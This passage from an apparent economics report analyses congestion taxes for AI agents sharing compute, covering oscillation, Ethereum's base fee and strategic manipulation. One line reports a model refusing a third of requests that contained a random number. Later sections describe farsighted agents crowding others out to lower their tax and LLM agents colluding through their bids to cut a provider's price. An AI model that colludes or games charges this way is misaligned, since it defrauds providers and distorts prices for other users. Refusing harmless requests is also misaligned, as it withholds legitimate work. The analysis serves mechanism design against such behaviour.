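In all three projects, the agents trained on a reward that included the tax or price, so training adjusted them to lose fewer points to the planner. An already deployed language-model agent may not respond to a charge unless someone retrains it or puts the price in its instructions. LOPT's results are therefore evidence about what a well-chosen tax can achieve once agents respond to it.

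The agents were also fairly naive opponents, because each treated the planner as part of its surroundings and could not work out how its behaviour would shape the taxes the planner learned to set. The workers that gamed the income tax exploited the pattern of the rates. A farsighted agent might go further and behave in a way that teaches the planner to set low rates.

The planner in LOPT could see exactly how much reward every agent received, which no provider can. A provider sees tokens and response times, and it can't count on customers to report truthfully what their jobs are worth.

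Learning by trial and error also takes many trials. *The AI Economist* used 400 million samples for the second stage of its training alone, and a provider could not impose random prices on its customers for that long. It would have to train the planner on simulated agents first. The resulting tax would be only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how agents respond to prices, and there is hardly any evidence about how language models respond.

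The averaging rule is the better choice for a queue or a batch of requests, where the provider can calculate the damage from the load and a rough cost of delay. It needs a handful of updates instead of millions, and anyone can check how it arrived at a rate. A trained planner is more useful for a shared pool of credits, where the harm from spending a credit now depends on jobs that have not yet arrived.

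## When learning agents oscillate instead of settling

The convergence theorem for the averaging rule assumes that agents settle down whenever the tax stays the same, but they may not. If many agents see the same delays and prices at once and react the same way, they can all leave a crowded server together and crowd the next one. This can happen without any agent deceiving or planning, and a tax that follows current use can make it worse.

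### Two servers and one signal

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, analyzed the simplest case. A large population of agents divides between two routes, which could equally be two servers, and the delay on each is proportional to its load. After every round, each agent looks at both delays and updates its probability of choosing each server by multiplicative weights, a common rule in machine learning. It multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that server's delay, where ε is the learning rate, and then rescales the two to add up to one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and delays of 3 and 5, an agent that had been choosing evenly would pick the faster server with 55% probability in the next round.

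Let x be the share of agents on the first server, and b the share at which both servers are equally slow. One round of learning changes the share as follows:

x → x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b)))

Here a is total demand scaled by the learning rate. If x is above b, the first server is slower, the exponential is greater than 1, and the share falls.

Close to b, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a × b(1 − b). The error shrinks as long as a × b(1 − b) is below 2. Above 2, the agents correct each error by more than twice its size, so they end up further away on the other side. The split therefore becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split and about 9.5 for a 70:30 split. Any fixed learning rate makes the split unstable at some level of demand, so a population that has always settled can stop settling just because it has grown.

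Beyond the threshold, a population with an even split ends up alternating between two states, with most agents on one server and then most on the other. With an uneven split, longer cycles appear as demand grows, and eventually the shares can become chaotic. Two populations that start almost alike may then endlessly drift apart and come close again.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that each server's share, averaged over many rounds, exactly equals its equilibrium share, so average use does not reveal the oscillation. But the average delay per agent rises, because most agents are on the server with the longest delay. It is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the minimum, where V is the average squared distance of x from b. When the equilibrium split is even, the average delay can approach twice the minimum.

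Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, found the same pattern for a much wider class of learning rules. They also found that in some cases the equilibrium withstands small disturbances, but populations that start further from it end up cycling permanently or behaving chaotically. A regulator who tested a price by changing the load slightly would not detect this instability.

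### What a tracking tax adds

Chotibut and colleagues did not consider a tax, but its effect follows from their map. If delay is proportional to load, one more unit of load slows every unit already on the server by the same small amount. The total harm to the others is that amount times the load, which equals the current delay. A tracking tax therefore equals the delay itself, and each agent responds as if the delay on both servers had doubled. The equilibrium share stays the same, but a becomes 2a, so the population starts to oscillate at half the demand it would without the tax.

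The regulator sets a fixed tax equal to the damage at the efficient split. Both servers are equally slow at that split, so the tax is the same on both and doesn't affect an agent's choice between them. More generally, a fixed tax can move the equilibrium, but it doesn't make agents react more strongly to a change in load.

The table starts with 60% of the agents on the first of two identical servers and sets a at 6 before the tax.

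| Round | Share on the first server, no tax or a fixed tax (a = 6) | Share on the first server, tracking tax (a = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The agents settle within a few rounds without the tax, but with it they end up alternating between about 7% and 93%, and the average delay is 74% above the minimum. An agent that always used the same server, whatever the signals, would wait 42% less than the agents that keep responding to them.

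The untaxed equilibrium in this model is already efficient, so the tax cannot improve efficiency, and the example shows only how much stability is lost. On most shared resources, the regulator would have to weigh that loss of stability against the benefit of reducing overuse. The model also keeps total demand fixed. A tax that led some agents to stop using the resource altogether would lower a and might stabilize the system.

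But doubling is a mild case, because damage often rises more than proportionally with load. Suppose two of the servers from the earlier queue example each receive 90 requests a second. Near that load, one more request per second raises the delay by 0.01 seconds and the damage by 0.19. A tracking tax would make agents' total cost twenty times as sensitive to load, so they would have to react about twenty times more gently to stay stable.

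### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a network of computers that runs its users' programs for a fee, has used a price of this kind since 2021. It processes transactions in blocks, each with room for a limited amount of computation. Every transaction pays a base fee per unit of computation, and the network recalculates the fee after each block:

new fee = old fee × (1 + 0.125 × (use − target) / target)

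Ethereum's base fee targets half-full blocks, so it rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. The fee is a charge on shared computation that follows current use, so it can oscillate as a Pigouvian tax can. It is not strictly a Pigouvian tax, because it is set to reach a chosen level of use rather than to match the measured damage.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) proves that for any step size, including 0.125, some groups of users make the fee chaotic. This happens when users value their transactions about equally. In one example, 3,000 transactions compete for each block of 1,000, and users are willing to pay between 200 and 230. A fee of 210 fills the block, so the next fee is about 236. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty and the fee drops to about 207, which fills the block again.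 The fee stays within 12.5% of the level that would meet the target, while blocks swing between full and empty.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022), holds that the fee is chaotic under almost all realistic conditions. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) disagree in *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, because real users differ widely in what they will pay. They show that the fee settles after a small disturbance if the step size times the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand falls when the fee rises by 1%) is below 2. They cite elasticity estimates for Ethereum of between 9 and 16.3, and prefer 12.45. With a step size of 0.125, the product is about 1.6, which is stable but not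 by a wide margin.

Leonardos and colleagues proved that average use stays close to the target even when the fee never settles, with blocks on average between 0 and 6.27% fuller than the target. The actual excess was about 2.9% at first and 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks. The excess occurs because a full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 and then by 0.875, which leaves it 1.6% lower. The fee would keep falling unless full blocks were slightly more common than empty ones. A version of the rule that changes the fee exponentially would meet the target exactly.

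This result is reassuring for Ethereum's designers, who wanted blocks to meet the target on average, but it would be much less reassuring for a provider whose customers suffer from delay. Suppose the server in the queue example alternates between long spells at 82 and 98 requests a second. The average is still the efficient 90, but average welfare falls from 81 points a second to about 63.

Delay in the signal makes oscillation more likely. Zhou and colleagues studied linked blockchains, where a user's action can start on one chain and finish later on another. The fee on the second chain then responds to conditions that have already changed. In their simulations, such links reduced the range of safe step sizes by up to 84.8%, and at Ethereum's step size more than half of all blocks were full. They calculate that two chains in Cosmos already use step sizes above the safe limit, but demand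 there has been too weak for the problem to appear.

Electricity pricing carries a similar risk. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, modelled a grid that passes wholesale prices directly to consumers. Prices became more volatile as consumers grew more responsive to them relative to producers, and the system could become unstable once consumers were more responsive than producers. A tax on AI agents works only if they respond to it, but agents that respond quickly and strongly are the most likely to make a tracking tax oscillate.

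### Sixteen agents, two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, saw language-model agents swing between two simulated servers much as multiplicative-weights learners do, although language models may not follow anything like that simple formula. Sixteen agents had one job each. In every round, server A could do six jobs and server B two, and a server that received too many requests chose among them at random.

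In one condition, the agents saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All sixteen agents first chose server A. The ten that A rejected switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight with unfinished jobs then went back to A. This happened in all twelve groups, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The two servers could have finished the sixteen jobs in two rounds, but the groups took four. When the agents did not see the counts, the rejected ones mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

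Ezaki and colleagues then examined a single decision. Server A had been out of service, nine agents still had a job to do, and there was one round left. The agents received a record showing that A was working again. If seven had gone to A and two to B, they would have finished eight jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and finished about six. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9.

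The agents were right that A was working, but all nine read the same text, and copies of one model that read the same text choose each option with the same probability. If that probability is close to 100% for one server, they all choose it. Even the best common probability, 74% for A, would yield only 7.4 jobs on average, because too many agents would sometimes choose the same server by chance.

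This also limits what a tax could do here. If the agents knew the capacities and how many others were competing, self-interest alone would lead each to choose A 81% of the time, and they would finish 7.29 jobs on average. The best tax would lower that share to 74% and raise the average by about a tenth of a job. As in Mori and Johnson's game, the agents would not learn from the tax which server each should use.

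Giving each agent a different random number supplied some of that missing information, although the prompt didn't say what the number was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, nine different numbers raised the average from 6 jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.1. The two conditions used the same set of numbers, and agents chose A almost equally often in both, so the gain came entirely from spreading the choices within each group. Gemini improved similarly, from 5.0 jobs to 7.25.

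Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, however, went on choosing A every time, and GPT-6 Luna hardly changed. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A worked for Sol and Haiku, which followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. A version that instructed only the agents with low numbers backfired with Luna, because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B.

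### A warning that everyone reads

An agent that noticed the crowd swinging back and forth could gain by doing the opposite, but if all the agents reason this way, they still move together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. With an even split, each agent travels for 60 minutes.

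| What the agents saw about the previous day | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Only their own past trips | 96 |
| The travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 |

The agents that saw only their own trips behaved like those in the mathematical model. Almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth without breaking up. Agents that also read the warning expected the others to take the recommended road, so about 96% of them stayed on the crowded one, and they were still there after 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

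The experiment had no toll. With a 47:3 split, a toll equal to the damage an agent causes on each road would double the gain from switching roads, from 69 to 138 minutes. That might have broken the deadlock, although agents that pass up a saving of 69 minutes a day are hardly responding to costs as the theory of the tax requires. A toll based on yesterday's traffic would only have given the agents that already changed roads every day another reason to do so.

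The prompts told all the agents to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged this kind of reasoning. The effect also varied between models. The warning made travel only 3 to 5 minutes slower for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its average travel time under the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default level of reasoning, got stuck on one road even with the tip alone, and averaged 92 minutes.

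People did far better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some participants regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced out. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini did not differ from one another in this way. When 15 of them shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

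### Damping the swings

The most direct remedy is to update the tax more slowly. If a regulator applies the averaging rule to the two identical servers from the mathematical model, with a weight of w on the latest measurement, similar arithmetic shows that the even split is stable if a is below 8 − 4w. A full tracking tax, with a weight of 1, gives a limit of 4. A weight of one half raises it to 6, and a weight of one tenth to 7.6. Slower updates can therefore remove nearly all the instability the tax adds, but they can't raise the limit above 8, because the agents still react to the delays themselves.

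A tax that updates slowly is often wrong. At Ethereum's step size, six full blocks in a row double the fee. At 0.004, the step size on a chain called Moonbeam, doubling would take 174 full blocks with the same target. Zhou and colleagues compared the two chains on a busy day. In Ethereum's fullest blocks, the price users paid had a correlation of 0.97 with the base fee. On Moonbeam the correlation was practically zero, because the base fee hardly moved and users competed by adding tips. Agents that can't pay for priority would presumably compete in other ways, such as sending more retries.

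A regulator can also smooth the price by letting it build up from past overloads. In *Pricing Mechanism for Resource Sustainability in Competitive Online Learning Multi-Agent Systems*, Tampubolon and Boche (2019) propose a rule that sets each resource's price to part of its old price plus an amount proportional to its current overload. Keeping none of the old price discards what earlier rounds revealed about the agents, while keeping all of it may drive the price so high that it no longer responds to changes in load. They also note that agents that are too sensitive to price may all rush to the cheapest resource, so a stronger price signal can make overloads worse. They prove that, with suitable settings, the average overload shrinks towards zero. But this average counts spare capacity in one round against overload in another, so it could shrink even if the load keeps swinging.

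Staggering the signal slows the agents' response rather than the tax's adjustment. If a random half of the agents see new delays and prices in each round and the rest carry on as before, each correction is half as large. In the two-server model, this doubles the tolerable demand, exactly offsetting the reduction caused by a tracking tax. But half the agents are always acting on old information, so the group responds more slowly when a server fails or demand jumps. An agent's owner also has a reason to get around the restriction, since new information is worth more when others don't have it.

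Sending different agents different messages can also help, but the right mixture is hard to know in advance. In the two-road experiment, average travel time fell from 71 minutes to 65 when 5 of the 20 agents received a warning and the rest saw travel times, but it rose to 80 when 15 received the warning. The format of the message matters too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. For Claude, the effect was reversed when the agents influenced each other strongly. If a provider's customers use several models, there may therefore be no single way to display a price that prevents synchronization across all of those models.

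Random numbers and random delays spread agents out only on average. Filling all eight places in the two-server experiment every time requires something that assigns each job to a server. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that can see all the waiting jobs, and they propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduling program. Either would be practical for one organisation's agents on its own cluster. A provider could also offer a single address and divide the requests among its servers, so that customers don't have to choose a server. Agents that choose among competing providers have no common scheduler, so a price that changes slowly, or only at announced hours, is safer for them.

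## Agents that influence the tax or collude against it

An agent that understands how its use affects the tax can influence it deliberately, unlike the agents that switched back and forth between servers, which did so unintentionally. Slow updates stop the oscillation but may not stop deliberate influence.

### One farsighted agent

A farsighted agent considers how its present use will change later tax rates and the other agents' behaviour. Suppose one of the four agents in the running example is farsighted and the regulator uses a tracking tax, so that each agent's rate equals the current total use of the other three. The farsighted agent picks an amount x and sticks to it. The other three adapt by treating their rates as fixed and settling on the use that suits them best.

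If each adapting agent uses y units, the agents around it use x + 2y in total. That total lowers the value of its work through congestion, and it is also the agent's tax rate, so it appears twice in the agent's condition:

70 − 4y − (x + 2y) − (x + 2y) = 0, which gives y = (35 − x)/4

Every extra unit the farsighted agent uses drives each of the others back by a quarter of a unit. The farsighted agent loses 3y points per unit to congestion and pays another 3y in tax, so after tax it earns:

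70x − 2x² − 6xy = 17.5x − 0.5x²

The farsighted agent earns the most after tax at x = 17.5, compared with the efficient 7. The other three agents cut their use to about 4.4 units each. Because each agent's tax rate depends on what the others use, the farsighted agent's rate falls from 21 to about 13, while the others' rates rise to about 26. The farsighted agent earns 153 points after tax instead of 98, and each of the others earns 38. Welfare falls from 980 to about 842, a loss of about three quarters of the 180 points that the tax had gained.

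Economists call an agent in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that commit to an output before their rivals respond. If its opponents follow a predictable rule, a leader can do at least as well as in the ordinary equilibrium, because it can choose its equilibrium amount and let them settle around it. It doesn't need to know their payoffs, since it can raise its use, wait, and see whether its rate falls. An agent that learns by trial and error to maximize its long-run earnings could find the same strategy, much as the workers in *The AI Economist* found a way to pay less income tax.

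The strategy lowers the farsighted agent's earnings at first. Suppose the agent jumps from 7 units to 17.5 while every rate is still 21. In each round the other agents settle, and the regulator then moves each rate halfway towards the latest damage. The agent loses 31 points in the first round instead of earning 98, and it needs eight rounds to earn more in total than it would have by staying at 7. If the regulator moves the rates only a tenth of the way each time, the agent needs 37 rounds. Slow updates therefore offer some protection against an agent that will finish its job soon, but very little against one that will share the resource for months.

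An owner whose agent earns only 38 points has a strong incentive to make it farsighted too. The table shows the results when several farsighted agents each choose a fixed level of use, taking the others' use as given.

| Farsighted agents | Use of each | Use of each adapting agent | Each farsighted agent's payoff after tax | Each adapting agent's payoff after tax | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
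| 0 | – | 7 | – | 98 | 980 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 153 | 38 | 842 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 91 | 30 | 907 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 77 | 38 | 957 |
| 4 | 7 | – | 98 | – | 980 |

An agent gains by becoming farsighted, whatever the others do. Yet two farsighted agents each earn less than they would if neither were farsighted. When all four agents are farsighted, there are no simple agents left to exploit, and use returns to the efficient level. The worst case is a single farsighted agent among simple ones, which could easily arise if one customer upgrades its agents before other customers do.

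### Committing to a rate

Foresight gains an agent very little under a fixed tax. If the regulator holds the rate at 21, each adapting agent uses (49 − x)/6 units, where x is the farsighted agent's use. The farsighted agent does best with about 8.2 units, earning 100 points instead of 98, and welfare is 978. Crowding out the others still reduces congestion a little, but it no longer lowers the agent's own tax rate. With no tax, the same foresight would raise an agent's payoff only from 200 to 204, so nearly all the damage comes from basing the rate on current use.

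The fixed rate doesn't have to be very accurate. With one farsighted agent present, any fixed rate from 5 to 39 gives higher welfare than the tracking tax. A regulator that suspects such an agent would do better to fix the rate at a rough guess than to keep adjusting it to new measurements.

Commitment is hard, though, because a regulator that learns something new will want to use it. This problem is known in central planning as the ratchet effect. A factory that produces a lot this year shows the planner what it can do, and the planner raises next year's target, so the factory holds back. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study the case where the planner can't bind itself to a procedure for revising the terms, which they consider the realistic one.

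A provider that raises its price whenever customers show they will pay more should expect them to hide what their work is worth. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found substantial ratchet effects of this kind in a laboratory labour market, but competition for workers nearly eliminated them. Customers that can switch providers may likewise have less reason to hide the value of their work, but agents on a company's only cluster cannot switch.

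In the ratchet effect, a factory produces less than it could because its own output raises its target. A farsighted agent under a tracking tax instead uses more than it should, since its rate depends on what the others use and it can lower that rate by crowding them out. The incentive reverses if one common rate rises with everybody's use. In *Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms* (2003), the regulator updates the tax based on the whole industry's past performance, and polluters cut emissions by more than the current tax justifies in order to get a lower tax later.

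Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, tested a common rate of this kind on students in 32 groups of four. Each student chose an output from 0 to 24 and would earn the most at 20 if there were no tax. The regulator's target was a group total of 48. After every period, the tax rose in proportion to any excess over 48 and fell in proportion to any shortfall. Students who ignored their influence on later rates would have brought the tax to 2,400 units of experimental money.

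The groups met the target, averaging 11.98 per student in the later periods, but the tax settled at about 1,266, roughly half of what it should have been. Some students held back because they knew exceeding the target would raise the tax. If all four students in a group reason this way, the tax can fall to zero and each will still choose 12.

Holding back production helps the whole group, so it invites free-riding. In one of the paper's calculations, three strategic players produce 9.6 each and keep the tax at 240, while a fourth who thinks only about the current period produces 19.2 and earns more than they do. Total production meets the target, but under the students' payoff formula, splitting the cuts this unevenly costs the group 27% more than if everyone produced 12.

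Manipulation did limited harm in this experiment because the regulator already knew the right total. The averaging rule has no such target. Still, the results suggest that a regulator of compute could make manipulation less attractive by starting the tax above its best guess and lowering it slowly. A faster adjustment lowered the final tax by about 450, and starting at 1,200 rather than 3,600 lowered it by about 530. When the tax started high, moved slowly and applied to each student's own output, it ended at 2,510, statistically indistinguishable from the right rate.

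### Taxes for agents that know the rule

Agents can learn how a regulator sets its rate by watching the rate rise and fall with use, or by reading the formula, which a public authority may have to publish. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, point out that economists had often assumed large airlines would take into account the delays they cause to their own flights but overlook their own effect on the toll.

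They consider two airlines at a congested airport. Each airline's toll per flight is the number of flights the other operates times the cost that one more flight adds to each of them. If that added cost is higher when the airport is busier, an airline can lower its toll by flying less, and both end up flying too little. In the four-agent example, an extra unit always adds one point of congestion cost, so an agent's own use doesn't directly affect its rate. The farsighted agent can change its rate only by influencing how much the others use.

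A queue is very different because delay rises ever more steeply as load increases. Suppose two large customers share the server from the earlier queue example, where the efficient load of 90 requests a second yields 81 points. With no tax, they send about 93 requests a second and obtain 80 points, because each already counts the delay to its own requests. With a tracking tax that both know how to influence, they send only about 83 and obtain 78 points, which is worse than having no tax.

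Brueckner and Verhoef propose replacing the per-flight rate with a total bill. Each airline pays for the entire increase in the other's congestion cost that its flights cause, compared with not flying at all. Each additional flight then raises the bill by exactly the cost it imposes on the other airline, and cancelling a flight doesn't reduce the charge on the rest.

This solves the airlines' problem but not the farsighted agent's manipulation of the tax. For the four agents, the bill equals an agent's own use times the others' use, which is the same as the tracking tax. The proof assumes that each airline takes the other's flights as given, but the farsighted agent profits by changing what the others do. A regulator could fix this by charging the agent for everything the others lose, including the work they give up when their own rates rise. But it would need to know their payoffs, and if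 it knew those, it could calculate the fixed tax instead.

Brueckner and Verhoef also derive a simpler toll that is more useful here. Every airline pays the same rate per flight, which depends on the total number of flights. Each extra flight raises the rate on all of an airline's flights, which gives an airline that knows the rule a second reason to hold back, so the rate is lower than the usual Pigouvian toll. Their formula covers two airlines, but the same derivation for the four agents gives a rate of 0.6 times total use. At the efficient total of 28 units, the rate is 16.8 points instead of 21.

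If all four agents know this rule and take one another's use as given, each uses 7 units and welfare is 980. If none of them notices its own influence on the tax, welfare is 976. If one is farsighted and the other three adapt, the farsighted agent uses 8.3 units and welfare is still 973. It can no longer escape the charge by making the others use less, since its own use counts towards its rate.

This works only if the agents are alike. Brueckner and Verhoef show that when airlines differ, no common rate of this form works in general unless the regulator computes it from the optimum. The figure of 0.6 also depends on the number of independent agents, and would be one third with two agents.

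Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, reaches a related result for a small number of polluters who each know something about their own costs that the regulator doesn't. A tax schedule tied to total emissions, which Karp calls a "smart tax", can lead them to the outcome they would choose if each cared about everyone's welfare. Karp considers it practical for small or moderate numbers of strategic agents, but not for vast numbers, because the agents would need to know too much. A regulator that can't commit to a fixed tax rate may therefore still be able to commit to a formula for setting it, if it chose that formula with manipulation in mind.

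Even a truly fixed tax can be manipulated before it is set. Brueckner and Verhoef note that firms may misstate their costs while the regulator is calculating the rate. Similarly, if a provider announces a week of measurement before it fixes its price, farsighted customers have a strong incentive to manipulate the measurements that week.

### Bidding for a share

The regulator can also let the agents' own payments set the price, so it doesn't need to know anything about their work. The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed such a mechanism for communication networks in 1997. Each user bids the total amount it will pay. The price per unit is the sum of all bids divided by capacity, and each user gets its bid divided by the price. If three agents bid 5, 3 and 2 points for 1,000 tokens a second, the price is 0.01 points and they receive 500, 300 and 200 tokens a second.

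Price-taking users buy capacity until one more unit is worth exactly the price. Since they all face the same price, the last unit is worth the same to everyone, and no transfer of capacity could raise the total value. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) asked how much of this value is lost when users realise that their bids raise the price.

A user with a share s of the capacity then stops bidding when:

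value of one more unit × (1 − s) = price

Small users behave almost as before, but a user with half the capacity acts as if extra units were worth only half their true value. Capacity therefore shifts from large users to small ones with less valuable work.

The worst case has one user whose work is worth 1 point per unit and a crowd of tiny users whose work is worth less. Let total capacity be 1. Efficiency requires giving everything to the large user, for a total of 1 point. If it bids for a share s instead, the price is 1 − s. The tiny users buy until the value of their work equals the price, so the rest of the capacity produces (1 − s) × (1 − s). The total is:

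s + (1 − s)²

This is lowest at s = ½, where it equals ¾. The tiny users' work is then worth half a point per unit, and they hold half the capacity. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that users who anticipate their effect on the price lose at most 25% of the attainable value at a Nash equilibrium, provided that each user's extra units are worth no more than its earlier ones and no user assigns a negative value to having no capacity. The same limit holds when users need several resources at once and bid for each, as an agent might for model calls and GPU time.

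That analysis treats capacity as fixed. On a server that slows down gradually, total use can grow, but at a rising cost. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, a sequel with the same main title, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) set the price equal to the cost of one more unit at the current load. If that cost rises at a constant or increasing rate, the loss is at most about 34%. As the cost curve approaches a hard limit on capacity, the bound for the cases they examine falls back to 25%.

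These limits apply only to Nash equilibria, in which each user takes the others' bids as given. In that setting they are reassuring, and the worst cases look unusual, but the limits don't cover a farsighted user that leads while the rest adapt, or users that act together.

### Language models that lower their bids together

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran Google's Gemini Pro agents in Kelly's mechanism. Each agent had its own session and could not see the others' reasoning or message them. In the most fully described case, two agents share one unit of capacity, and the whole unit would be worth 2 points to either of them. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the capacity and keeps 0.5 points after paying.

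The agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff converged on the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously, and where their bids went depended on their first moves.

A third prompt gave the agents the "key insight" that if everybody lowers their bids by the same factor, the allocation stays the same and everyone pays less. It also included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish a high one. The agents followed this advice. In one run, the first agent dropped its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first received a third of the capacity but still earned 0.57 points, more than before, and it decided to stay at 0.1 so that the other would come down too. If both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9 points.

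Yao and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to cooperate when they play several rounds and know that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. The bidding game doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the prompt gave the agents the whole plan. The runs do show that agents can carry out a collusive plan while communicating only through their bids, so an owner who wanted lower bills would need only a paragraph of instructions to get them to collude.

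Groups of three or more agents could also cooperate when they saw one another's individual actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not cooperate, although the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. A provider can therefore make this kind of collusion harder by publishing the price and keeping individual bids private. This protection disappears with two bidders, since each can subtract its own bid from the total, and it may weaken as models improve.

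The paper measures success by what the agents keep after paying, so it counts every payment as a loss rather than a transfer. When both agents cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, the provider loses four fifths of its revenue, but each agent still gets half the capacity, the server is just as busy, and welfare stays at 2 points.

The harm comes later, because the price has fallen from 1 to 0.2 although capacity is just as scarce. Suppose a third agent arrives whose work is worth only 0.3 points per unit. It would stay away at a price of 1, but it bids at 0.2. If the other two hold their bids at 0.1, it does best by taking about 18% of the capacity, which lowers welfare by about 16%. The low price would also mislead a provider that uses it to decide whether to buy more servers.

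Yao and colleagues also tested a game in which each agent picks a quantity and every unit lowers the value of all the others, as in the four-agent example. Two agents each cut their quantity from the Nash level of 5 to the joint optimum of 3.75 within five rounds. When the experimenters made one of them take too much, the other retaliated until it cut back. Cooperation faded as the last round approached. If the lost value is congestion, the agents achieved the restraint that a Pigouvian tax is meant to produce without being taxed.

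### Collusion over use

A regulator could therefore end up taxing agents that have already solved the problem. If the four agents in the running example choose their use jointly, they pick the efficient 7 units each without any tax.

With the tax of 21, the group earns 4 × (49x − 5x²) after tax, which is highest at x = 4.9. Total use falls from 28 units to 19.6, and welfare falls from 980 to about 892, because the tax charges the agents a second time for harm they had already counted. Each agent earns 120 points after tax, compared with 98 if they all acted separately, so the tax doesn't remove the reason to collude.

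A firm with market power already produces less than it should, so a tax equal to the full harm of its pollution can reduce output too far. The right tax is lower and can be a subsidy. Brueckner and Verhoef credit this general point to the economist James Buchanan, who made it in 1969. For agents that share a resource and fully coordinate their use of it, the right tax is zero.

A tracking tax does even worse against a group that knows the rule. Each agent's rate equals the others' use, so the group can lower every rate by all using less. Each agent uses about 4.4 units and earns 153 points, and welfare is 842. Payoff and welfare are the same as with the lone farsighted agent, but this time the resource is underused. A regulator that sees only low use and a rate of 13 might conclude that demand is weak.

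Partial collusion is harder to sustain. Under the fixed tax, if two of the four agents coordinate, each earns 96 points, less than the 98 it would earn if all four acted separately, because the other two use the capacity the pair gives up. If three coordinate, each earns 103, while the fourth earns 143. Each agent would therefore prefer that the others form a cartel without it. The same problem hinders Coasean bargaining, but here it helps the regulator.

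Agents with a single owner are the exception, because the owner can configure them to coordinate. A company can legitimately tell its fifty agents not to delay one another. A provider that taxes each agent as a separate user would then overcharge them, just as the road formula overcharges small teams. The provider should treat the company as one user and charge only for the delay to other customers. But it has to know whether the company really coordinates its agents, because fifty agents that merely share an account still need a price to keep them from crowding one another.

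### Pushing down Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum's base fee shows how participants might manipulate an automatic price when real money is at stake. The fee falls by 12.5% after an empty block, and the block producer chooses what goes into each block. The network destroys the base fee and the producer keeps only the tips that users add, so the producer would prefer a low base fee and high tips.

*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) describes how a block producer can lower the base fee. The producer leaves one block empty and gives up the tips on it. If the network randomly picks the same producer for the next block, the producer fills that block only to the target, to keep the fee low. Users who were willing to pay the old fee can now offer most of the difference as a tip. The producer continues for as long as the network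 keeps picking it.

The plan pays if the producer's chance of getting the next block exceeds:

normal tip / (fee reduction + tip that users still offer)

If the normal tip is 4% of the base fee and users keep half of it, the chance must exceed 0.04/(0.125 + 0.02), or about 28%. Azouvi and colleagues note that one organisation already held more than 30% of the network's staking power, which determines how often a participant produces blocks. They calculate what would be profitable but do not report that anyone has done it. Their model also assumes steady demand and users who respond with higher tips.

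An earlier analysis found that producers gain nothing by departing from the rules, but it assumed that they care only about the current block. Producers who also consider later blocks can gain by doing so, and foresight changed the result for the four agents too.

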